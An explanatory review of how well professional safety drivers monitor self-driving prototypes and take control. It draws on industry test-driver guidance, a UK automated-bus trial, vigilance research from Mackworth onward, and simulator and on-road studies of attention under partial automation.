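# How well professional test drivers monitor self-driving vehicles and take over from them

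## What does a test driver have to do, and why is it hard?

A test driver is trained and paid to sit at the controls of a vehicle while a prototype automated driving system drives it. The test driver watches the road and the system's behaviour, and takes control when the system makes a mistake. Companies also call test drivers safety drivers or safety operators, and the term in engineering standards is "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Developers of self-driving cars, trucks and buses need test drivers to protect other road users, because a prototype has to drive in real traffic before anyone knows how well it copes there.

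Researchers who study the supervision of automatic equipment, and more recently those who study motorists whose cars steer themselves, keep finding that people watch poorly when little happens and are slow to step in when something does. A test driver's job may therefore be harder than it looks, even though the hands and feet have little to do for most of a shift. Unlike those motorists, test drivers have employers who select, train, pay and monitor them and forbid them to use a phone. The main question is whether these differences prevent the problem seen in consumer drivers, given that test drivers spend most of a working day in the driver's seat.

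### The levels of automation, and where a prototype fits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. This is the partial automation that manufacturers sell to consumers. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. A Level 3 system may still require the person to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe state without help. Level 5 would work anywhere a human can drive.

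These levels describe what a finished system should do, and a prototype isn't finished. A test driver supervising a Level 4 prototype therefore has none of the freedom that a future Level 4 passenger is meant to have. The driver's duty is much closer to that of a Level 2 owner, who has to watch all the time and can't count on a warning.

Test drivers work under different conditions from car owners who use partial automation. An owner chooses when to switch it on, uses it for the length of a trip, and has software that the manufacturer considered ready for sale. A test driver follows the employer's route and test plan for hours, in a vehicle whose software may have changed since the last shift. The employer may have picked the route because it is difficult for the system. The test driver also doesn't make the constant small corrections that keep a person busy when driving by hand, and has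 to watch the automation as well as the road.

### What companies ask of test drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE, published recommendations for test drivers in November 2019, the year after a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. AVSC (2019) is voluntary and covers Level 4 and 5 prototypes on public roads. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years, with no serious moving violations in the last three. They should also take a drug test and a driving test, and interviewers should look for people who like new technology but aren't naively confident in it.

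Training starts in a classroom and on a closed course, with ordinary manual driving and evasive manoeuvres. Trainees then learn about the automated system, its sensors and its known weaknesses. Instructors create failures on the closed course so that trainees can practise catching them. Engineers call this fault injection, and AVSC rules it out on public roads. Trainees finish with supervised driving in traffic and later take refresher courses, because a test driver may go a long time without needing some of these skills.

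A shift begins with a check of the vehicle and its sensors and a briefing on software changes, known limitations, the route and the weather. On the road, the test driver may not use a personal phone, eat, smoke or wear headphones. AVSC recommends a driver monitoring system, with either live alerts or recordings that the company reviews later. In early testing, a second person should ride along to share the work so that the test driver can concentrate on safety. After the shift, the crew reports what happened, including every unplanned intervention.

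As a baseline, AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for how difficult the roads are, how mature the system is and how rested the driver is. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers, and refers companies to the legal limits for pilots, truck drivers and train crews. Those limits are eight hours or more, and the people they cover mostly do rather different work.

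AVSC also recommends limiting conversation on board to the safe operation of the vehicle. This isn't clearly right, because conversation can distract a driver but may also keep a bored one awake.

The rules have since become more formal. SAE International (2020) incorporated the consortium's text into its own recommended practice for road testing, and in July 2026 its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) added an exam that individual drivers can take to certify their skills. Waymo, which runs its own fatigue programme, joined the consortium in 2023, as did Uber. AVSC reported in 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited the test-driver procedures of the developer Argo AI. Such an audit can establish what a company requires of its drivers, but not how long they keep their eyes on the road.

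### A shift in practice

*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports interviews with six professional bus drivers, with 4 to 16 years' experience, who supervised an automated minibus in a 2023 trial in Oxfordshire, England. Shifts ran from 07:00 to 18:30 with two half-hour breaks, and the drivers usually worked two days a week. Two drivers shared the bus and swapped seats every hour or two. Their training took less than two full days and included no formal test, although each had to complete at least two loops of the route in the driving seat.

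The first service was a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20 mph limit. Three of the six drivers said they needed to take control two to four times per circuit, or once every three to six minutes, in addition to driving manually where the rules always required it. This kept them fairly busy, unlike a driver monitoring a mature prototype that makes one serious mistake a month.

### The steps of an intervention

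A takeover is the change from automated to human control of the vehicle. Sometimes it follows a takeover request, a warning from the vehicle that the human must take control. A silent failure comes with no warning, so the human has to notice it unaided. Prototypes are prone to silent failures because software that has failed to detect a pedestrian cannot warn the driver about that pedestrian.

In its broad sense, "disengagement" means any switch out of automated mode during testing, whether the vehicle or the test driver starts it. California's testing rules define it more narrowly, as a switch that follows a detected failure or that safe operation requires. AVSC dropped the term because it found the everyday usage too loose, with people also applying the word to a planned stop for a rest.

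Suppose a prototype is travelling at 40 mph towards a stopped van and does not slow down. The test driver has to see the van, judge that the automation will not avoid it, decide what to do, brake or steer, and then stabilise the vehicle in its lane and in the surrounding traffic. At 40 mph the vehicle covers about 18 metres every second, and the driver can lose a second at any of these steps.

Seeing the hazard depends on attention, so research on long periods of monitoring, mind wandering and phone use applies here. Drivers have to keep their eyes on the road, but that isn't enough, because a person can look straight at a van while thinking about something else.

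Manual driving has no real equivalent to judging that the automation will not cope. A motorist who sees a stopped van brakes, but a test driver must also predict whether the system is about to brake, and the evidence that it won't may arrive very late. One of the bus drivers told Flower and colleagues that the minibus had gone up on a kerb at a roundabout that same day, and that he had not taken control at once because the bus usually corrected itself. About four months earlier, at the start of the trial, the same group of drivers had been taking over for every small reason. Their growing trust was reasonable, as the software had improved and they had learned its habits, but it also made them wait longer before acting. An experiment that starts with a takeover request skips this judgement, so its takeover times are weak evidence of how quickly drivers respond to silent failures.

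The decision to act also depends on what the employer wants. The trainer's rule for the bus drivers was to take back control if in doubt. He also told the interviewers that the company liked to keep the bus in automated mode as much as possible, though he insisted that safety came first. Most test programmes presumably face a similar tension, because every takeover prevents them from seeing what the system would have done next.

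Acting is the step that studies of takeover time measure best. Keeping hands near the wheel helps, and AVSC includes hand position among the things a driver monitoring system might warn about. The bus drivers reported no trouble taking control, which they most often did by pressing the brake. Stabilising the vehicle is harder to judge from takeover time, because a fast takeover can still end in a swerve. Studies of steering and braking after the switch bear on this last step. A driver's hands can be back on the wheel before the driver has worked out what is going on, and an international technical report, *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving*, separates the physical side of regaining control from the cognitive side.

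A good test driver can sometimes avoid the whole sequence by acting early. AVSC describes the job as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle during them, and the bus drivers did learn to anticipate. They knew, for example, that the minibus braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, and some took over before it got there. Such knowledge gives test drivers an advantage over ordinary car owners, but it helps much less with failures they haven't already met or heard about in a briefing.

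### Out of the loop

Bainbridge (1983) set out the theory behind these worries in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. The operator's manual skill fades from lack of use, but taking over requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, so someone who must act at once has to rely on minimal information. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing.

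Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That figure shouldn't be applied directly to driving, because traffic offers more to look at than a steady dial does. Her advice on fast failures carries over better. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. In public-road testing, a human has to handle many failures that happen this fast.

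Later researchers described the operator as "out of the loop", meaning that the person no longer follows the automation and the situation well enough to step in at once. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that supplies decisions, did some or all of the work. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. The level of control they had kept also made a difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The task involved navigation decisions but no steering or braking, so the study supports the mechanism but does not measure a test driver's delay.

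*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposes definitions based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does neither is out of the loop. A test driver who does the job properly stays on the loop for the whole shift. A driver can stop monitoring without moving, which makes the lapse difficult for a camera, a colleague or the driver to notice.

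### Why a better prototype can be harder to supervise

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) explains why the job may not get safer as the software improves. A company that wants to show its testing is safe has to consider both the failures it expects and how well human supervisors cope with failures of that kind and frequency. Koopman and Osyk ask for a supervisor who is alert, responds in time and manages the failure adequately, and for a pattern of failures that a human can effectively supervise.

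The arithmetic is simple. Say the prototype fails *f* times an hour, the driver reacts too late with probability *m*, and a driver who does react in time does the wrong thing with probability *w*. The hourly rate of failures that nobody corrects is

*f* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *w*]

Making a prototype more reliable can make it more dangerous to test if its driver becomes worse at catching failures. In a hypothetical example, a prototype fails once an hour and its driver mishandles one failure in 1,000, so an uncorrected failure occurs every 1,000 hours on average. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable. If the driver, who now has fewer failures to catch, mishandles one in 50, an uncorrected failure occurs every 500 hours, twice as often as before. Only measurement can show whether real drivers get that much worse. The industry does accept the direction of the effect, and AVSC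 warns that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches as failures become rarer.

### What being a professional might change

Selection, training and supervision plausibly help with several steps of an intervention. Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults, gives drivers practice in acting and stabilising the vehicle, and briefings help them better judge what the system can handle. It is less clear how much these measures help drivers notice a hazard. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier research in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* and concluded that maintaining attention was likely to be a primary challenge for people in charge of automated buses. They also said these staff might suffer from passive fatigue, the tiredness and loss of engagement that come from having too little to do.

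All six Oxfordshire drivers told Flower and colleagues that supervising the bus was never boring, and none reported difficulty concentrating. They felt less tired than after a normal bus shift, and most would have accepted stints longer than two hours. Such accounts from professionals doing the real job are unusual and useful. But these drivers had applied for the role and were proud of it, they did it two days a week for five weeks and later for seven, and they had to keep correcting the bus. Flower and colleagues did not record eye movements or takeover times, and drivers may never realise that their attention lapsed if nothing went wrong at the time.

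## Why do people miss more as a long watch goes on?

Even well-trained, motivated people can miss more as a watch goes on. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for the blips that marked German submarines. Despite extensive training and a clear desire to do well, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on military crews, treats the psychologist Norman Mackworth's response as the start of systematic research on vigilance.

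### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth took up the problem in 1943 and published his results in 1948. He wanted to find the best length for a radar shift, so he built a laboratory version of the job that consisted almost entirely of watching. The observer watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, which the observer had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

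In the two-hour version, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the remaining hour and a half. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many other tasks produce it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. This smooth decline is an average, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals' performance rarely follows it closely.

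Mackworth also found that observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Waiting for a telephone call while watching the clock made others worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came after an hour and the caller urged them to try harder. Adding a second display, which showed an aircraft supposedly about to enter a danger zone where observers should expect more signals, made no difference.

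The telephone result is hard to interpret because the call both interrupted people and encouraged them. Either way, people who had been missing signals could detect them a moment later, so the decline was at least partly reversible without rest.

### Worse perception or more caution?

Until the early 1960s, most researchers only counted how many signals people caught. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how the British psychologist Donald Broadbent challenged this practice at a symposium in 1961. He pointed out that false reports sometimes fall along with correct ones as a watch goes on. If people were only getting worse at telling signals from non-signals, they should make more false reports.

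Broadbent turned to signal detection theory, in which every event, signal or not, gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. The amount of evidence varies from one occasion to the next, but signals give more on average. The observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. People can therefore miss a signal because they can't tell it from a non-signal (low sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before they respond (a strict response criterion).

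Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of signals that the person reports, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

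A *d′* of zero means that the person can't distinguish signals from non-signals at all. A positive *c* means that the person leans towards not responding. Here is a hypothetical watch:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Late | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |

The observer misses twice as many signals at the end of the watch, almost entirely because they have become more cautious about reporting one. Their sensitivity (*d′*) has barely changed. If *c* had stayed the same, the change in *d′* would have lowered hits only from 85% to 84%.

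For a test driver, a hit is a takeover when the automation was about to fail, and a false alarm is a takeover that proves unnecessary. The Oxfordshire bus drivers' growing willingness to let the bus correct itself looks like a rising criterion, although it developed over months and not within a shift. Their criterion would be difficult to measure because it isn't obvious how many "non-signals" there are in an hour of traffic, whereas the pointer movements in the clock test can be counted.

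### Why rare signals are missed more often

Baddeley and Colquhoun showed in 1969 that the criterion depends strongly on what people expect. Their observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows containing a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36% across conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that hits and false alarms both increased when signals were more common. The criterion became stricter as the watch went on, especially where signals were rare, while *d′* did not change.

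Some of this caution is rational. If *p* is the proportion of events that are signals, the observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should respond only when the evidence favours a signal by a ratio of at least

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If an observer with a *d′* of 2.6 regards misses and false alarms as equally bad and uses the best criterion for each signal rate, they will catch 86% of signals when 36% of events are signals, but only 42% when 2% are. The observer's ability to see is the same in both cases.

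The relative harm of misses and false alarms matters a great deal in road testing, where a miss may kill someone and a needless takeover usually loses a little data. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer in the 2% condition should catch about 90% of signals and accept a false alarm on one harmless event in ten. The rarity of hazards therefore makes a test driver more inclined to wait, while the danger of a miss makes them more inclined to take over. Which has more influence depends partly on how the driver understands the employer's priorities.

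People also seem to learn the signal rate as they go. According to one explanation of the decrement, called probability matching, observers first overestimate how common signals are and respond too often, then respond less until their responses roughly match the number of signals. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports probability matching as a major contributor to the decrement. In a related finding, people looking for something that is rarely there are more likely to miss it when it is. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study visual searches such as baggage screening, call this the prevalence effect.

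People's expectations about how often signals appear can persist after the rate changes. In several experiments, people who first practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in that test. This lends mild support to the closed-course fault injection that AVSC recommends, if the effect carries over from simple displays to driving.

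However, signals that count as rare in the laboratory can be much more frequent than those on the road. Mackworth's came about 36 times an hour. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one partially automated vehicle that needed its driver to act once every 150 to 250 miles on the road. At 60 mph, that is once every two and a half to four hours, so a watch as long as Mackworth's could easily contain no signal.

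### When sensitivity really does fall

Growing caution doesn't fully explain why people miss more over time. In 1963, the same year Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a stricter criterion, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a fall in sensitivity (*d′*). Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for occasional pauses. Sensitivity fell even when observers had to choose which of several intervals contained the signal, a method that largely removes the effect of the criterion.

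In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such findings. He thought that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, about 2.5 seconds apart or less, and the observer must also compare each event with a standard held in memory. He called tasks that require this comparison from memory "successive". In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once.

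His 1979 experiment tested the idea with sounds. In the simultaneous version, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone inside one of them. In the successive version, they heard a series of identical tones and listened for one slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Each version ran at 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so everyone became more cautious. Only the group doing the fast successive task lost sensitivity.

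See and colleagues complicated this result in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies of adults, covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is fairly large. The effect size was 0.72 for fast successive tasks with sensory signals, much as Parasuraman would have expected. But it was 0.91 for slow simultaneous tasks with sensory signals, where he would have expected no loss of sensitivity. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from only seven conditions. Much more data support the broader finding that sensitivity losses extend well beyond fast successive tasks.

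Test driving seems to be a successive task, because a driver who wonders whether the vehicle is braking too late has to compare its braking now with a memory of how it normally brakes. Events involving other road users also come quickly and irregularly. In other respects the job is easier than a laboratory watch. A stopped van stays in view, unlike a double jump of a pointer, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people don't get worse at detecting persistent signals as a watch goes on. Longer signals are also generally easier to catch, with the benefit levelling off at about four seconds, though a test driver may not have that long.

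Studies of complicated displays have also produced contradictory results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, sometimes for several hours, and found little or no decline. Their observers still missed many signals, at the beginning as well as the end, so steady detection over a long shift doesn't rule out poor monitoring.

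### How much of the loss is an artefact?

The dispute over sensitivity has recently turned to how to measure it. Detection rates alone can't separate sensitivity from the criterion, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate either reliably.

When false alarms are very rare, a rise in *c* can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer's true *d′* stays at 4 while *c* rises from 1 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. False alarms also become rarer, but they were already so rare (about one in 740) that an experimenter who presents 100 non-signals in each period will probably record none in either. Since *z*(0) is infinite, the experimenter has to replace both zero rates with a small number, say 0.5%. The calculated *d′* then drops from about 3.6 to 3.1, although the observer's sensitivity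 hasn't changed.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many published losses of sensitivity arise in this way. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named everyday objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for animals. For the other group, some words were lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Across all responses, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When the researchers compared only targets with lures, where false alarms were common enough to measure, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer appeared to fall.

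Fraulini and colleagues objected on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues overlooked large parts of the literature, and reject the idea that sensitivity never falls. But they accept that having few false alarms, or periods when people stop responding, can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't.

A newer method varies how strong the signals are and fits a curve to the chance, *P*, that a person reports a signal of strength *x*:

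*P*(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) × Φ[(*x* − *a*) / *b*]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, *g*, is how often people respond regardless of the evidence, and the lapse rate, *l*, is how often they fail to respond no matter how strong the signal is. A stricter criterion raises *a* and moves the curve sideways, poorer sensitivity raises *b* and makes the curve less steep, and lapses lower its maximum. Lapses are the most worrying of these changes for road safety, because a person who has stopped paying attention to the road may miss a large, obvious hazard as readily as a small one.

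McCarley and Yamani applied this method in 2021 and found that over time people became more cautious, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues used it in 2023 on data from a large earlier study, they found evidence for lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity that the data had seemed to show. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) also cites a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

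Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) note in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that extensive research on vigilance has still not produced a consensus. On balance, the case for growing caution and more frequent lapses is now stronger than the case for a general loss of sensitivity, though sensitivity may well decline in some demanding tasks.

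### Rival explanations

Describing the decline as caution or lapses doesn't explain why it happens. The cause matters to employers because drivers may need rest if watching uses up mental resources, or more to do if they have too little.

Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the view that watching is hard work. In their view, vigilance tasks demand continuous attention, which uses up limited mental resources without giving people a chance to replenish them, so performance declines. This view is supported by findings that harder tasks often produce steeper declines and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, published in 2026, also cites experiments in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to hold spatial information in memory. But Hemmerich and colleagues note that other experiments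 found no effect of memory load.

The weak point of this explanation is the word "resources". Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, complain that decades of research have produced no agreed definition. The brain also doesn't appear to run short of fuel in any simple sense. Its overall energy use hardly differs between rest and a demanding task, and local blood flow changes by 5% or less. Without an independent measure of resources, researchers risk treating the decline in performance as evidence that resources have run out, then using that to explain the decline. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain this way, since a message shouldn't restore resources that have run out. A defender could reply that people keep a reserve for emergencies, and some researchers have suggested that glycogen, a form of stored sugar in the brain,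 might serve as one, but nobody has established that glycogen causes the decrement or its reversal.

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues started from the opposite observation, that monotonous tasks demand too little of people, so their attention drifts and routine behaviour takes over. In their test, people see a stream of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing for that digit suggests that the person has slipped into responding mindlessly. People who make more of these errors also report more everyday slips of attention, and patients with more severe brain injuries make more of the errors.

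Other findings fit this account. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and making a task more varied or engaging can improve performance. But more demanding tasks often make the decline worse, which boredom alone wouldn't explain. The digit test also may not measure what its inventors intended. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study that linked errors on the test to an excessive readiness to respond and concluded that the digits were too easy to tell apart for a good test of vigilance. In one experiment, performance declined under both low and high mental load but not under a moderate load, which would suggest that both explanations are partly right. Researchers haven't always replicated that result.

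Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to avoid the conflict by proposing that resources don't run out. In their resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal. The supply of resources stays the same, but control weakens over time, so a growing share goes to unrelated thoughts. This explains lapses better than simple depletion does, and it allows for a sudden recovery. However, there is little direct evidence for the account. One study found a small correlation between how much people's control declined and the size of their decrement, and another found no decline in control over time. The account also doesn't clearly explain why control weakens.

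Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a possible reason. In their opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh, usually unconsciously, what they gain from the current task against what else they could be doing or thinking about. An hour of watching for something that doesn't happen makes the alternatives look better. Some of the best recent evidence comes from experiments by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, which Lupiáñez and colleagues discuss. When people were more motivated or more interested in a task, their mind wandering and use of other media increased less over time, and their performance declined less.

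That is hard to reconcile with an unavoidable loss of capacity, but it doesn't show that motivation is enough to sustain attention. The wartime radar observers had about as strong a reason to concentrate as anyone could, yet they still missed more as their watches went on, and rewards in the laboratory sometimes help only briefly. The model is also difficult to refute, because if a well-paid person stops paying attention, one can always say that the unseen alternative must have been worth more. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory proposed so far explains the whole pattern.

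Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters impose a pointless watch on people who wouldn't otherwise choose it. A study mentioned by Hemmerich and colleagues gives this some support. It found no fall in sensitivity over time in mammogram reading, where the stakes are high and the task has an obvious purpose. But they also cite declines in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving, so the problem isn't confined to artificial tasks. Hancock's argument also offers limited reassurance about test drivers because, although their work has a purpose, the employer decides the route, the length of the shift and what they must watch for.

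## How quickly does attention fade when the car drives itself?

In driving simulators, people watching for hazards from an automated car usually get worse at it, mostly within about the first 20 minutes. On real roads, researchers find a less consistent decline, and some find hardly any difference from manual driving. They have mainly tested students and ordinary motorists, and few of their drives lasted longer than an hour without a stop. AVSC's baseline for test drivers is a break every two hours, so the evidence covers the first hour of a stint much better than the second.

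### Hazard detection in the simulator

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The team then ran a larger experiment to see whether harder monitoring made attention fade more. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises the results. The participants were 60 licensed drivers, mostly students of about 20. Their car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road. Every two or four seconds it passed another car waiting at a junction, which stayed in view for a third of a second. About one waiting car in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one.

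Even in the easiest condition, people caught only about 88% of the dangerous cars in the first ten minutes. Over the whole drive, accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, depending on the condition. Nearly all of the decline occurred between the first and second ten-minute periods, much as in the classic laboratory vigilance experiments.

False alarms fell too, so people had become more cautious about pressing the button. The practice drive may have contributed, because one car in ten was dangerous during practice, roughly twice the rate in the main drive. Greenlee and colleagues also calculated a loss of sensitivity, but about 11% of their false-alarm rates were zero, which can make growing caution look like poorer perception. It is therefore less certain why detection fell than that it fell.

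People missed more when the cars came faster or appeared on an unpredictable side, so the researchers concluded that monitoring overloads drivers. If so, the decline should also be steeper in the harder conditions. On average it was, but with 15 people in each condition the difference was not statistically significant. Even the slow condition required a judgement every four seconds, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a driver has almost nothing to judge.

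To find out whether automation itself was responsible, the same team compared it with manual driving and found that vigilance declined more during automated driving (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*). Detection stayed steady in the manual drive, according to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024). With automation, people made more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from safely stopped cars. False alarms had held steady in the team's first experiment and fallen in the second, so these studies don't show whether automation makes a driver more or less ready to respond.

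*Mind the road* (2025) again compared automated and manual driving, with 28 people in a simulator. Detection did not slow significantly overall, but responses to hazards became slightly slower during the automated drive and stayed fairly stable during the manual one. Keeping the car centred in its lane also became harder over time in the manual drive, so driving by hand doesn't prevent every kind of decline.

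Attention can fade without a change in simple reaction times. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), 20 people supervised a simulated car on a six-lane motorway for 42.5 minutes. Their reaction times did not change significantly, but their blinking and pupil size did, and their minds wandered more. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured the P3, a brain response that grows when a person gives more attention to a stimulus. As the session went on, people felt sleepier and their P3 responses shrank. This decline occurred across successive drives, so it can't be attributed to automation alone.

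### Measuring attention on real roads

Researchers can't put hazards in front of people on a public road, so several teams use the Detection Response Task instead. In the version used in Utah, a small device taped to the driver's arm buzzes every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button against the steering wheel.

Biondi and colleagues used a detection task of this kind with four partially automated cars, a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. They divided the driving into eight periods and found that performance declined over time. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that the decline was steeper with automation than without. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi's team attributed the differences between cars to the cars' displays and controls. The study is the clearest evidence that performance declines with time on the road as it does in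 the simulator.

A University of Utah team working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same four models. In *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) tested 24 younger and 24 older drivers in each car on two interstate highways. With automation on, drivers responded slightly more slowly to the signals and missed slightly more of them. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers were paying *more* attention to driving, which left less for a signal on the arm. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) supported this interpretation. All the differences were tiny, however, with automation accounting for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure.

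So one team took slower responses as a sign of failing vigilance, and the other as a sign of engagement. Both could be right, because a driver may concentrate hard at the start of an automated drive and still tire during it. But the detection task alone can't show whether a driver is watching a lorry or daydreaming, and averaging over the whole drive hides any change during it. The Utah comparison is good evidence that automation doesn't immediately make motorists inattentive, but much weaker evidence that they can stay attentive.

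Other differences in study design favour the road drivers. They had real traffic to look at and could be hurt if they ignored it, whereas Greenlee's participants did little except judge nearly identical grey cars. A buzz on the arm is much easier to detect than a bumper sticking out into a foggy lane. Task length matters too, since McWilliams and Ward note that a short task may show no decrement.

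### Weeks of use

In all these experiments, the automation may have held people's attention because it was new. That novelty wears off quickly for test drivers. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues therefore lent partially automated cars to 30 commuters who had never used such a system. They tested the commuters on the road, let them use the cars for six to eight weeks, and then tested them again.

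At first, responses to the detection task again suggested that drivers paid more attention with automation than without. After the weeks of practice, their attention during automated driving had fallen significantly on the simpler of the two highways, although EEG showed no such loss. Test conditions were rather favourable for staying alert, because participants had to have slept at least six hours, a researcher sat in the car, and drivers pulled over between drives for the researcher to check the electrodes.

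Cameras recorded the same people on their commutes, with no researcher aboard. They used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the car warned them more often as they grew used to it, which Strayer and colleagues took as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. But they looked no more tired with the automation on than when driving by hand. As the weeks passed, they did more unrelated things in both manual and automated driving, so growing familiarity with the car or the route may partly explain the increase.

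*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 drivers for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using partial automation than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did these things more often in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group already did them often at the start.

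What drivers experience with the system may matter as much as how long they have used it. In a recent pair of simulator experiments in Munich, 45 people each supervised a partially automated car on an urban commute for five 25-minute drives. For 22 people, the system worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 received five takeover requests per drive. A driver monitoring system warned anyone who looked away for too long, and the share of time people spent with their eyes off the road stayed at about 20% in both groups.

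Near the end of the last drive, the car failed without warning to respond to a speed-limit sign and a construction barrier. Drivers who had dealt with takeover requests reacted sooner than those who had seen nothing go wrong. One of the 23 in the first group hit the barrier, compared with two of the 22 in the second. There were too few collisions to compare the groups, but the difference in reaction time fits the concern that a prototype becomes harder to supervise as it improves. A test driver who intervenes several times an hour is regularly reminded that the system can fail.

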